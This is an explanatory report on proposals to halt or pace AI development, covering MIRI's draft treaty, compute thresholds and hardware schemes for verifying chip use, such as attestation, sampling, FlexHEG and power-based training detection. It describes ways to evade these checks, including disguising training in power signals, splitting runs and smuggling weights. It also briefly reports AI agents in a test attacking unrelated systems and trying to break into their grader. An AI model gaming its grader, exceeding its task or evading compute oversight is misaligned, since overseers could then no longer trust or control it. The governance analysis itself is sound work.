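# Whether privacy-preserving verification and benefit-sharing answer the critics of AI development halts

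## Halt proposals and the objections of surveillance and exclusion

An AI development halt is a binding stop to AI training or research beyond a set limit, lasting until agreed conditions are met. Most halt proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and would leave existing systems in use. Critics raise two recurring objections. The first is that enforcing a halt would require a degree of monitoring, or a concentration of power, that free societies should refuse. The second is that a halt would lock in the lead of a few states and firms and deny everyone else the technology or a say in it. Advocates have answers to both objections that are now detailed enough to examine piece by piece.

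The argument for a halt starts from the way companies build AI. A modern system is a very large set of numbers, which an automated process called training adjusts until the system performs well on its data and tasks. Nobody can tell from these numbers what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, conclude that developers are not on course to solve this problem before somebody builds a superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence with goals its makers did not choose could permanently take power from humans. They add that a halt would help with other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI.

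It is unclear how many specialists accept the premise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance lower. MIRI answers that one in ten is far beyond the risk that governments tolerate from nuclear power. A country that accepts the figure still cannot do much about it alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States would give it about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact limited to the United States and China might provide a couple of years.

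### Why chips are the point of control

AI chips are easier to find than software or ideas, which can be quickly copied and shared across borders. The specialised chips that provide compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, cost around $30,000 each in 2025, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Only a few firms can make them, led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Officials could therefore track new chips from the factory and look for older ones through supply records, power consumption and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are.

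A halt can also set limits in terms of chips and the operations they perform. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip sold by the American company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which developers must accept monitoring or may not train at all. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chip as training, so an inspector who finds a busy data centre still has to determine whether it is training a new model or running an existing one.

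FLOP are a proxy for a system's abilities, which are what people worry about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit those abilities directly, but no one can confidently predict them before training, while the number of operations is fairly easy to define and measure. The same number of operations also yields more ability every year as algorithms improve.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The text that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is an unusually detailed halt proposal, with articles, definitions and a commentary on each. It aims to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce such a system, the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt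 to build one. The proposal depends mainly on four numbers.

| What the agreement counts | Limit | What follows above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in a training run | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, possible monitoring |
| Compute in a new training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Compute in further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a move to a monitored facility |

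Developers need no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. Above that threshold, they must disclose their training code, their training data and an estimate of the run's size before they start, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve in writing. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, though the agreement's technical staff can ask for copies of the model during training. The draft allows exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

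The ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than what companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure as a buffer against better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The agreement would also limit post-training, which here means further training of models that predate it. Developers have released many of these models for anyone to download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large efforts to improve them.

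The 16 H100-equivalent threshold for registering clusters is there to protect the training rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week, but someone who stayed under the threshold to escape notice would need about two years to train a single banned model with 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the chips never idled.

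Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it by location and serial number, and move it into a declared facility. Inspectors might have to be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an international airport. The state would update its list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad. Broken chips would count as working until someone had certified their destruction. Only members could own or operate hardware that might, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Members would enforce this with export controls, then sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt the offending project. The draft also restricts some AI research.

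Scher and colleagues suggest three conditions for lifting the halt: a mature field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with years of successes behind it, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry development forward. None of these conditions has a date, which matters a good deal to anyone who expects to lose from a freeze.

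Other halt proposals are looser. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a template published by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, mainly proposes a worldwide ban on developing systems above an agreed amount of compute. It leaves the creation of an enforcing agency to later negotiation. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, proposed caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second on running one. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the threshold for MIRI's ban, and the cap on running a system corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre's caps would affect almost only very large data centres, whereas MIRI's cluster rule reaches three ordinary AI servers in the same building. How intrusive a halt would be therefore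 depends heavily on where its limits are set. MIRI set its limits low because higher ones leave more room for algorithms to improve beneath them.

### Halting and pacing

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for development to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among them. They endorsed pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work keeps up, without stopping training. Unlike a halt, pacing sets no limit on how capable AI systems can eventually become.

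*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues at length for pacing. Two things had changed Amodei's mind. First, AI was doing a growing share of building the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about that summer. Second, during a test run by OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

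Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It is meant to gain time, and in his view even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. ABC News reports three possible international agreements, in increasing order of difficulty: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing of models before release; and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei likened the speed limit to Cold War caps on missile numbers, which limited the potential destruction while leaving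 each side its deterrent.

A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared at the end of November. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The essay outlines a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement, and Anthropic has taken some first steps on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that these include a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, and a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model.

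People who want a halt consider this close to nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop the car but only eases off the accelerator.

Halting and pacing differ widely on the ceiling, but an agreement between rival states would need verification in either case. Amodei concedes that checking compliance with pacing would be a serious challenge. It might even be harder than checking a ban, because inspectors would have to find out what a company uses its models for, and they could not learn that by counting computing operations. Pacing is also open to the charge of exclusion, since Amodei would keep American export controls in place while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

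### The political position at the end of 2026

Officials voiced concern about AI as the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded to a week in which a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were unravelling and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that on 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres asked the world to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". Guterres also wanted a multilateral framework for managing the risks, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called for regulation of AI and the large technology companies. These officials spoke mostly of pacing and control. Aguirre asked for more, including licensing, criminal liability for executives and a narrow halt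 to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement.

US President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also proposed renaming AI "super intelligence", so the phrase in American government documents from that autumn means AI in general, not superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

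A few days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit of 23 to 25 September, Washington and Beijing did establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the American one in substance. It was a small step, and the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). In mid-November, with the next round of talks due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

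At home, the White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

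Neither the accord nor the hotline caps compute or opens a data centre to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues had written a year earlier that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and events in the autumn of 2026 supported this, at least on the American side. The replies to the two objections are therefore still designs. One can check their engineering and the record of comparable treaties, but there is no working halt to observe.

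### The two objections and the three replies

The surveillance objection is that enforcing a halt requires monitoring, or a concentration of power, that free societies should refuse. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from MIRI's own text. Governments would have to know the location of every half-million-dollar cluster. Foreign inspectors would read the code and data of companies and universities, and training data can contain medical records, trade secrets and classified material. Intelligence agencies would hunt for undeclared chips and monitor people able to do forbidden research. These powers would last as long as the halt, perhaps for decades, and a government could turn them on its domestic opponents. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their scheme lend themselves to authoritarian abuse and that verification could leak sensitive information. They answer that the present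 course is worse because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of a superintelligence, but that comparison will persuade only those who already expect a superintelligence. The surveillance needed may also have grown since they wrote. Their draft concentrates on training, but they warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. Amodei's description of 2026 sounds like the beginning of that automation.

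The exclusion objection is that a halt freezes the lead of a few states and firms and denies others the technology or a say in it. Under MIRI's thresholds, the 50 to 100 models that had crossed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 could stay in service, and most frontier development happens in the United States and China. Without a special exemption, a country that had built nothing comparable could not catch up during the halt. A ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka that wanted to train a medium-sized model on its own languages would need written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A state that thought these terms unjust and stayed out would lose access to the hardware and might face sanctions for trying to get it. Delay would also affect countries unequally, since places short of doctors and teachers may have the most to gain from better AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure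 for permitted uses could draw reluctant states in, but the excluded countries would still ask who decides which uses are permitted.

Advocates answer the surveillance objection by proposing hardware that proves how chips are used, so that an inspector could confirm that a training run stayed under the limit without learning anything about its code or data. They answer the exclusion objection by proposing benefit-sharing, which means giving other countries compute, access to AI systems or money earned from AI. This could happen through international agencies with shared access to AI, or through development funds modelled on the peaceful-use bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states give up weapons and accept inspection in return for help with civil nuclear technology. The MIRI draft already borrows from that treaty, and its preamble imitates the treaty's promise that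 all parties will share in the benefits.

The same three questions apply to each reply: whether it works, as engineering or as an institution; whether the critics who raised the objection accept it; and what would remain of the objection if it worked exactly as promised. The answers can differ. For example, a chip might keep a developer's data perfectly secret without addressing the complaint that two governments decide who may train a model at all.

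## How a chip can prove its use without revealing the work

The simplest way to check a halt is to let inspectors see everything. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) recommends roughly that. American and Chinese inspectors would read the messages, work logs and code of the other country's AI companies. The companies would lose little, because spies can already steal most of their secrets. The plan needs no new technology, but it is close to what critics of surveillance warn against. Other advocates of a halt want hardware that would give inspectors the same assurance with much less access.

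*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides verification into separate tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the work the developer declared, that this work obeys the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that nobody is hiding more chips. Verification hardware mainly helps with chips that inspectors already know about.

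### Attestation

Nearly all the designs use two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or create a second file with the same hash. A developer who hands over the hash of a document today can therefore produce the document next year and prove that it has not changed, which cryptographers call a commitment. A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

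Attestation combines the two. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or activity that an outsider can check, and a typical exchange goes like this:

1. During production, the manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip, in memory that ordinary software cannot read, and records the matching public key. Inspectors learn that a chip with this identity exists. Nobody should learn the private key, including the chip's owner.
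2. The inspectors send the chip a random number that they have never used before, known as the challenge. The owner learns only that a check is under way. Without the challenge, an owner could record one good answer and send it again for ever.
3. Protected hardware in the machine supplies a hash of the software that it has loaded. Engineers call this the measurement. Nothing has left the machine yet.
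4. The chip signs the challenge and the measurement together. The owner can read this message on its way out, and so knows exactly what the inspectors will receive.
5. The inspectors check the signature against the public key, make sure that their random number has come back, and look up the hash in a list of approved software. They now know that a genuine chip had loaded an approved program. They have learned nothing about the data that the program handled.

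Inspectors can interpret a hash only if they already know which software it belongs to. If it covers the developer's own training code, they must read that code first, which reveals the secret. Designers avoid this by hashing a monitoring program that anyone may read and having that program examine the private work on the machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes both approaches. In the simpler one, keys in the hardware sign both a temporary key and a record of the software loaded at the start. The temporary key signs whatever code and data the developer loads afterwards, and an auditor reviews the full logs. In the more advanced one, a program inside the machine does the auditor's job and signs a certificate that the work passed.

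Such a program must run where the machine's owner cannot interfere with it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the owner should not be able to read or alter. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the industry developed this protection, called confidential computing, for commercial reasons, and that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. In a demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on data they did not show one another. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not intend it to withstand a great power.

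### Shavit's scheme

An attestation describes one chip at one moment, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors therefore need a record of the whole run that the developer cannot alter. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how to make one, and several later designs borrow from the scheme.

The method relies on the trace that training leaves in memory. Training adjusts numbers called weights, and a large model has too many of them for one chip, so each chip in the cluster holds a slice. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly pause the work, copy the slice to the developer's own storage and compute a hash of it. The chip would keep the hash, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights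 just beforehand.

The developer keeps a training transcript with the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The inspectors get only hashes of these records. They choose some chips at random and either visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. There they compare serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read out the stored hashes. For every hash they find, the developer must name a transcript that explains it.

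To test the explanation, the inspectors pick a few short segments of the transcript. A small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world, repeats the training from one saved copy of the weights to the next. The result should be very close to the recorded one, but not identical, because the hardware introduces slight noise. The cluster then runs whatever tests the agreement requires, such as adding up the operations, and reports a pass or a fail. The data, code and weights stay inside the cluster, so the inspectors see only serial numbers, hashes, the verdict and perhaps a few figures on how far the weights moved between copies.

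All this depends on how hard it is to invent a false history. A slice of weights contains millions of numbers or more, determined almost entirely by the run's data and settings, so it should be very difficult to construct a different history that ends in the same slice. Shavit does not prove this, and leaves a provably secure protocol as an open problem. Researchers had already fooled earlier protocols of this type. Some simple tricks are easy to prevent, though. For example, a developer might claim that a logged slice was just the random starting point of a run that had not yet begun. The rules can prevent this by requiring every run to start from numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed, which inspectors can check.

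Inspectors do not need to open every machine. Suppose that a share *p* of the chips took part in an undeclared run. A chip chosen at random is innocent with probability 1 − *p*, and *s* such chips are all innocent with probability (1 − *p*)^*s*. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*

If 5 percent of the chips took part in the run, a sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent took part, the inspectors need about 300 chips for the same confidence. These figures assume that every chip in the run logged a hash. Shavit's fuller version multiplies *p*, the share of chips that took part, by the chance that a participating chip logged one. That chance is 95 percent over 30 days if chips save a slice once every ten days on average, so the inspectors need 62 chips instead of 60.

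The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so 60 are as good a sample from a million as from ten thousand, provided the guilty share is the same. In practice it will not be. A run of a given size needs a given number of chips, and these make up a smaller share of a larger stock. Shavit calculated how many H100s inspectors would have to check each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

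| Size of the run | Stock of 100,000 chips | Stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that 232,000 checks a year would be needed for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as the H100. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. MIRI's proposed ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times lower, and would need about 2,300 inspectors by the same arithmetic. The MIRI draft would gather chips in monitored facilities, which should make each check easier, but a low threshold still adds to the total work of inspection.

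A cheat gains little by spreading a run out over time. Using fewer chips for longer gives inspectors more rounds of sampling, and Shavit found that it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, even for a run that takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection. A cheat might do better by borrowing a few chips from each of several companies, and inspectors would then have to treat all of them as one pool.

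Verification adds overhead through pauses, storage and replays. A single copy of the weights can take up terabytes, and Shavit expected the total overhead to grow in line with the amount of computing a developer does. Developers might accept 1 percent overhead far more easily than 20 percent.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Shavit's inspectors find a violation after it happens. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a design for checking the work as it runs and, if the parties want, blocking work that breaks the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. A small auxiliary chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else. Its design is open, so rival states can study it for hidden functions, which they could hardly do with an Nvidia chip. A tamper-proof case surrounds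 both chips. If somebody breaks into the case, sensors wipe the keys, and the parties can also arrange for the break-in to destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor can draw on the chip's incoming and outgoing data, instructions, memory contents, activity counters and power use. It then produces a signed certificate with a statement such as "this model took less than X FLOP to train", without revealing the exact number.

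Adding up operations across a cluster can count the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. If each chip added the incoming total to its own, the first chip would now show 5,000 operations instead of the correct 3,000. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. It sends this log ahead of any outgoing data. The receiving processor copies the entries it lacks and keeps the higher count where both logs have an entry. With a million chips, the log takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

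A developer could still try to pass off one large run as several small ones by feeding a half-trained model back in as though it were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the hardware accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ this way.

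The costs are still guesswork. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on Nvidia's fast links between chips would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from its memory about 11 percent. They guess that developers would accept a rise in total cost of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent if regulators insisted, and 20 percent with support at the highest level. The cheaper options fit within these limits, but the full version fits only with strong political backing.

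Unlike the other designs, FlexHEG can enforce rules as well as check them. The guarantee processor could stop working unless it received a software update every few months, and the chip's owner, one government or a group of states could approve the updates. Even if the certificates disclose almost nothing, whoever approves the updates can decide what the world's AI chips will do. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to sign each update.

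### Location from signal delay

A register of chips is useful only while the chips remain at their recorded locations. Inspectors could visit and count them, or the chips could report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a chip would exchange signed messages with servers around the world, which would time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Replies to several servers narrow down its location. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it look nearer.

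The method uses a signature and a few response delays to estimate the region a chip is in. Inspectors would learn that the chip is in eastern China, for example, but not which building it is in. The method needs no visits and hardly any computing power, but it requires new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones. It also fails if someone extracts the private key, because they could install the key in another machine near the right servers and move the real chip anywhere.

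### Recording the network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's network traffic instead of its chips. A gateway hashes all data entering or leaving the data centre and sends the hashes to inspectors, while the developer keeps the data. The inspectors can later choose any hash and require the developer to supply the original data to a separate facility, which repeats the computation and checks it without showing them the data.

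Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of the output from the other's equipment. The developer can check that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that nobody has altered them on the way. The gateway also overwrites the parts of a data packet where someone could hide a message, using random numbers that neither side controls. To produce these, each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

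Sampling works as in Shavit's scheme. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries.

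By their own estimates, a developer could hide about 0.1 bits of information in every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, because repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same output. A developer could then smuggle 40 million bits a second out of a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, which is enough to take out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable output would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that achieves this for one of its large models. The gateway also cannot prevent a secret computation inside the building, although it makes the results hard to take out.

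The inspectors would never read the queries that users type into a chatbot, but the developer would have to store all the queries and answers for as long as the agreement required. It could therefore no longer promise users that it would delete a conversation immediately.

### Telling training from inference

Measuring a data centre's power consumption is one way to tell whether it is training a model or running one. During training, many chips repeatedly compute together, exchange results and update the model's weights, and power consumption rises and falls with each cycle. Running a model, known as inference, has no such cycle shared across the chips.

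In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it was not trained on. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise.

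A power meter for the whole building is less intrusive than a probe on each chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator made no attempt to hide, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs and raised false alarms 1 percent of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding they then tried, only wildly varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. In its strongest form, this concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, their detection method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with one false alarm per thousand. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute.

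The longer observation also matters for honest operators. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in each would flag an innocent data centre about three times a day, and each alarm would give inspectors a reason to ask for a closer look at private work.

Other researchers use different signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses hardware readings that take no computing time. The researchers trained their classifier on more than 1,400 records, and 59 of the study's 93 training tasks were disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the operator's declaration with the current that the chip draws, including cases in which someone inserted training into a period of declared inference.

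Inspectors could also make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model's text output takes up very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need to enter the building to check the cables, but they would not need to see the code.

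All of these methods assume that training and inference will remain different activities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons to doubt that they will: developers now make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and adapting finished models has become more powerful. Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would then become less and less useful.

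### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a classic illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls, one red and one green, which look the same to her. A friend wants to convince her that they differ without saying which is which. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. Somebody who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so their chance of getting 20 answers in a row right would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red.

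The developer starts with a computer program and a hash of the private data. Software translates the program's steps into equations, and the developer produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the data behind the hash satisfies them. In principle this is the best reply to the surveillance objection, because both sides can rely on mathematics instead of trusting an enclave, a sealed case or a neutral building to get the computation right.

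In 2023 Shavit judged these methods far too inefficient for long sequences of training steps on models with billions of weights, and gave them a minor role, such as proving how far apart two saved copies of the weights are. Even an efficient proof that one run stayed under the limit could not show that the developer had no other run under way elsewhere. To check that, inspectors need to link the proof to the chips, which again requires logs, gateways and meters.

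### The Oxford Martin design

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and a large group of colleagues around the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, combined several of these ideas in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They looked for a way for a state to show that all the computing in its data centres followed the rules without revealing the content. They called this ideal "verifiable confidential computing" and proposed two ways to come close to it.

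One approach uses the confidential computing already present in leading AI chips. The other adds new devices to the network, each with a single narrow purpose. An AI chip is among the most complicated things people make, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. A simple network device does not need the most advanced manufacturing. Rival states could produce it together in an older factory, or test it thoroughly afterwards, and then attach it to their existing chips.

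The developer's data centre generates commitments to everything it processes, including code and settings, and passes them to the inspectors. The developer later submits the data to a second, neutral data centre. The parties build, run and guard this centre together, and neither can read its contents. Computers there hash the data and compare the result with the commitments, so the developer cannot substitute harmless data. They then run the inspectors' tests and release the results. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware in both buildings beforehand and monitor it afterwards.

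The privacy protects the inspector's tests as well as the developer's work. Harack points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who had read the tests could train a model to pass them while still defying their purpose. Harack also sees an advantage in using a program instead of human inspectors, who remember what they have seen. Both sides can read the program line by line beforehand to check that it will pass on only the agreed result.

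Harack and colleagues were deliberately pessimistic. They assumed that developers would learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms would improve fast, and that the rules might have to cover the work of armies and intelligence agencies. A scheme that works under these assumptions is more convincing, but it also has to include small data centres, so inspectors would have many more sites to cover and would see less at each one.

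Much about the network version is still unknown, including its cost at full scale, and it needs more research before anyone could install it. Harack and colleagues also don't settle whether automatic checks would be enough or whether people would have to judge the unclear cases. The answer affects privacy, because a person deciding whether a strange result is a violation will want to see what caused it. The two versions could run side by side, so a cheater would have to defeat both.

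### What the ideal design reveals and hides

If every part worked, inspectors from a rival state would learn:

- how many registered chips there are, who owns them and roughly where they are
- that the approved monitoring software or devices were in operation, and that nobody had tampered with them
- that no run above the limit took place on these chips
- whether each declared model passed the agreed tests
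- the hashes of the developer's data, which mean nothing to anyone without the originals

They would not learn:

- the training data
- the weights of the model
- the code and settings of the run, or the exact number of operations below the limit
- the queries that users sent and the answers they got

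## What inspectors would still learn, and how secure the hardware is

Harack writes that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance "without having to spill their secrets". A design that worked perfectly would keep the text of users' chatbot conversations secret. But inspectors would also collect facts about the chips, from which they could infer a good deal about the people and organisations that use them.

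### What leaks from a working design

The first source of information is the register of chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require each member to declare the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the limit, and how the chips are connected. Training needs much faster links than inference, so the connections would show which sites could train a large model. Members would also need approval to move chips, and inspectors could watch the move. A rival could compare successive registers to work out what a company was buying and how fast it was expanding.

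A power meter also shows when a data centre is busy and how much electricity it draws. Readings from a probe that Gargiulo and Kulp attached to an H200 were usually enough to distinguish training from inference. The probe is hard to fool because it bypasses the operator's software, but for the same reason the operator has little control over what it picks up. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other research in which physical signals revealed the architecture and weights of models, and even text that users had typed. The text leaked from "mixture of experts" models, in which only some parts of the model process each word. Knowing which parts were active was enough to reconstruct much of what the user had written.

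A less sensitive probe might reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier did almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. An agreement could require an instrument that records no more than that. The experiments measured only what kind of work a chip was doing, so they don't show whether the coarser signal would still reveal text or weights.

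### Users, companies and states

Users, companies and governments have different things to lose, and the same measure can be harmless to one of them and costly to another.

| What inspectors receive | Users | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Nothing about individuals | Size of investments, ability to train large models | Location and size of government computing |
| Power readings | Possibly text, if the readings are very detailed | Timing of training runs, possibly the model's design | Unusual activity at a sensitive site |
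| Training code and data | Personal records in the data | Methods and sources of data | Classified material |
| Hashes of network traffic | Nothing directly, but the operator must keep their conversations | Volume of business | Volume of activity |

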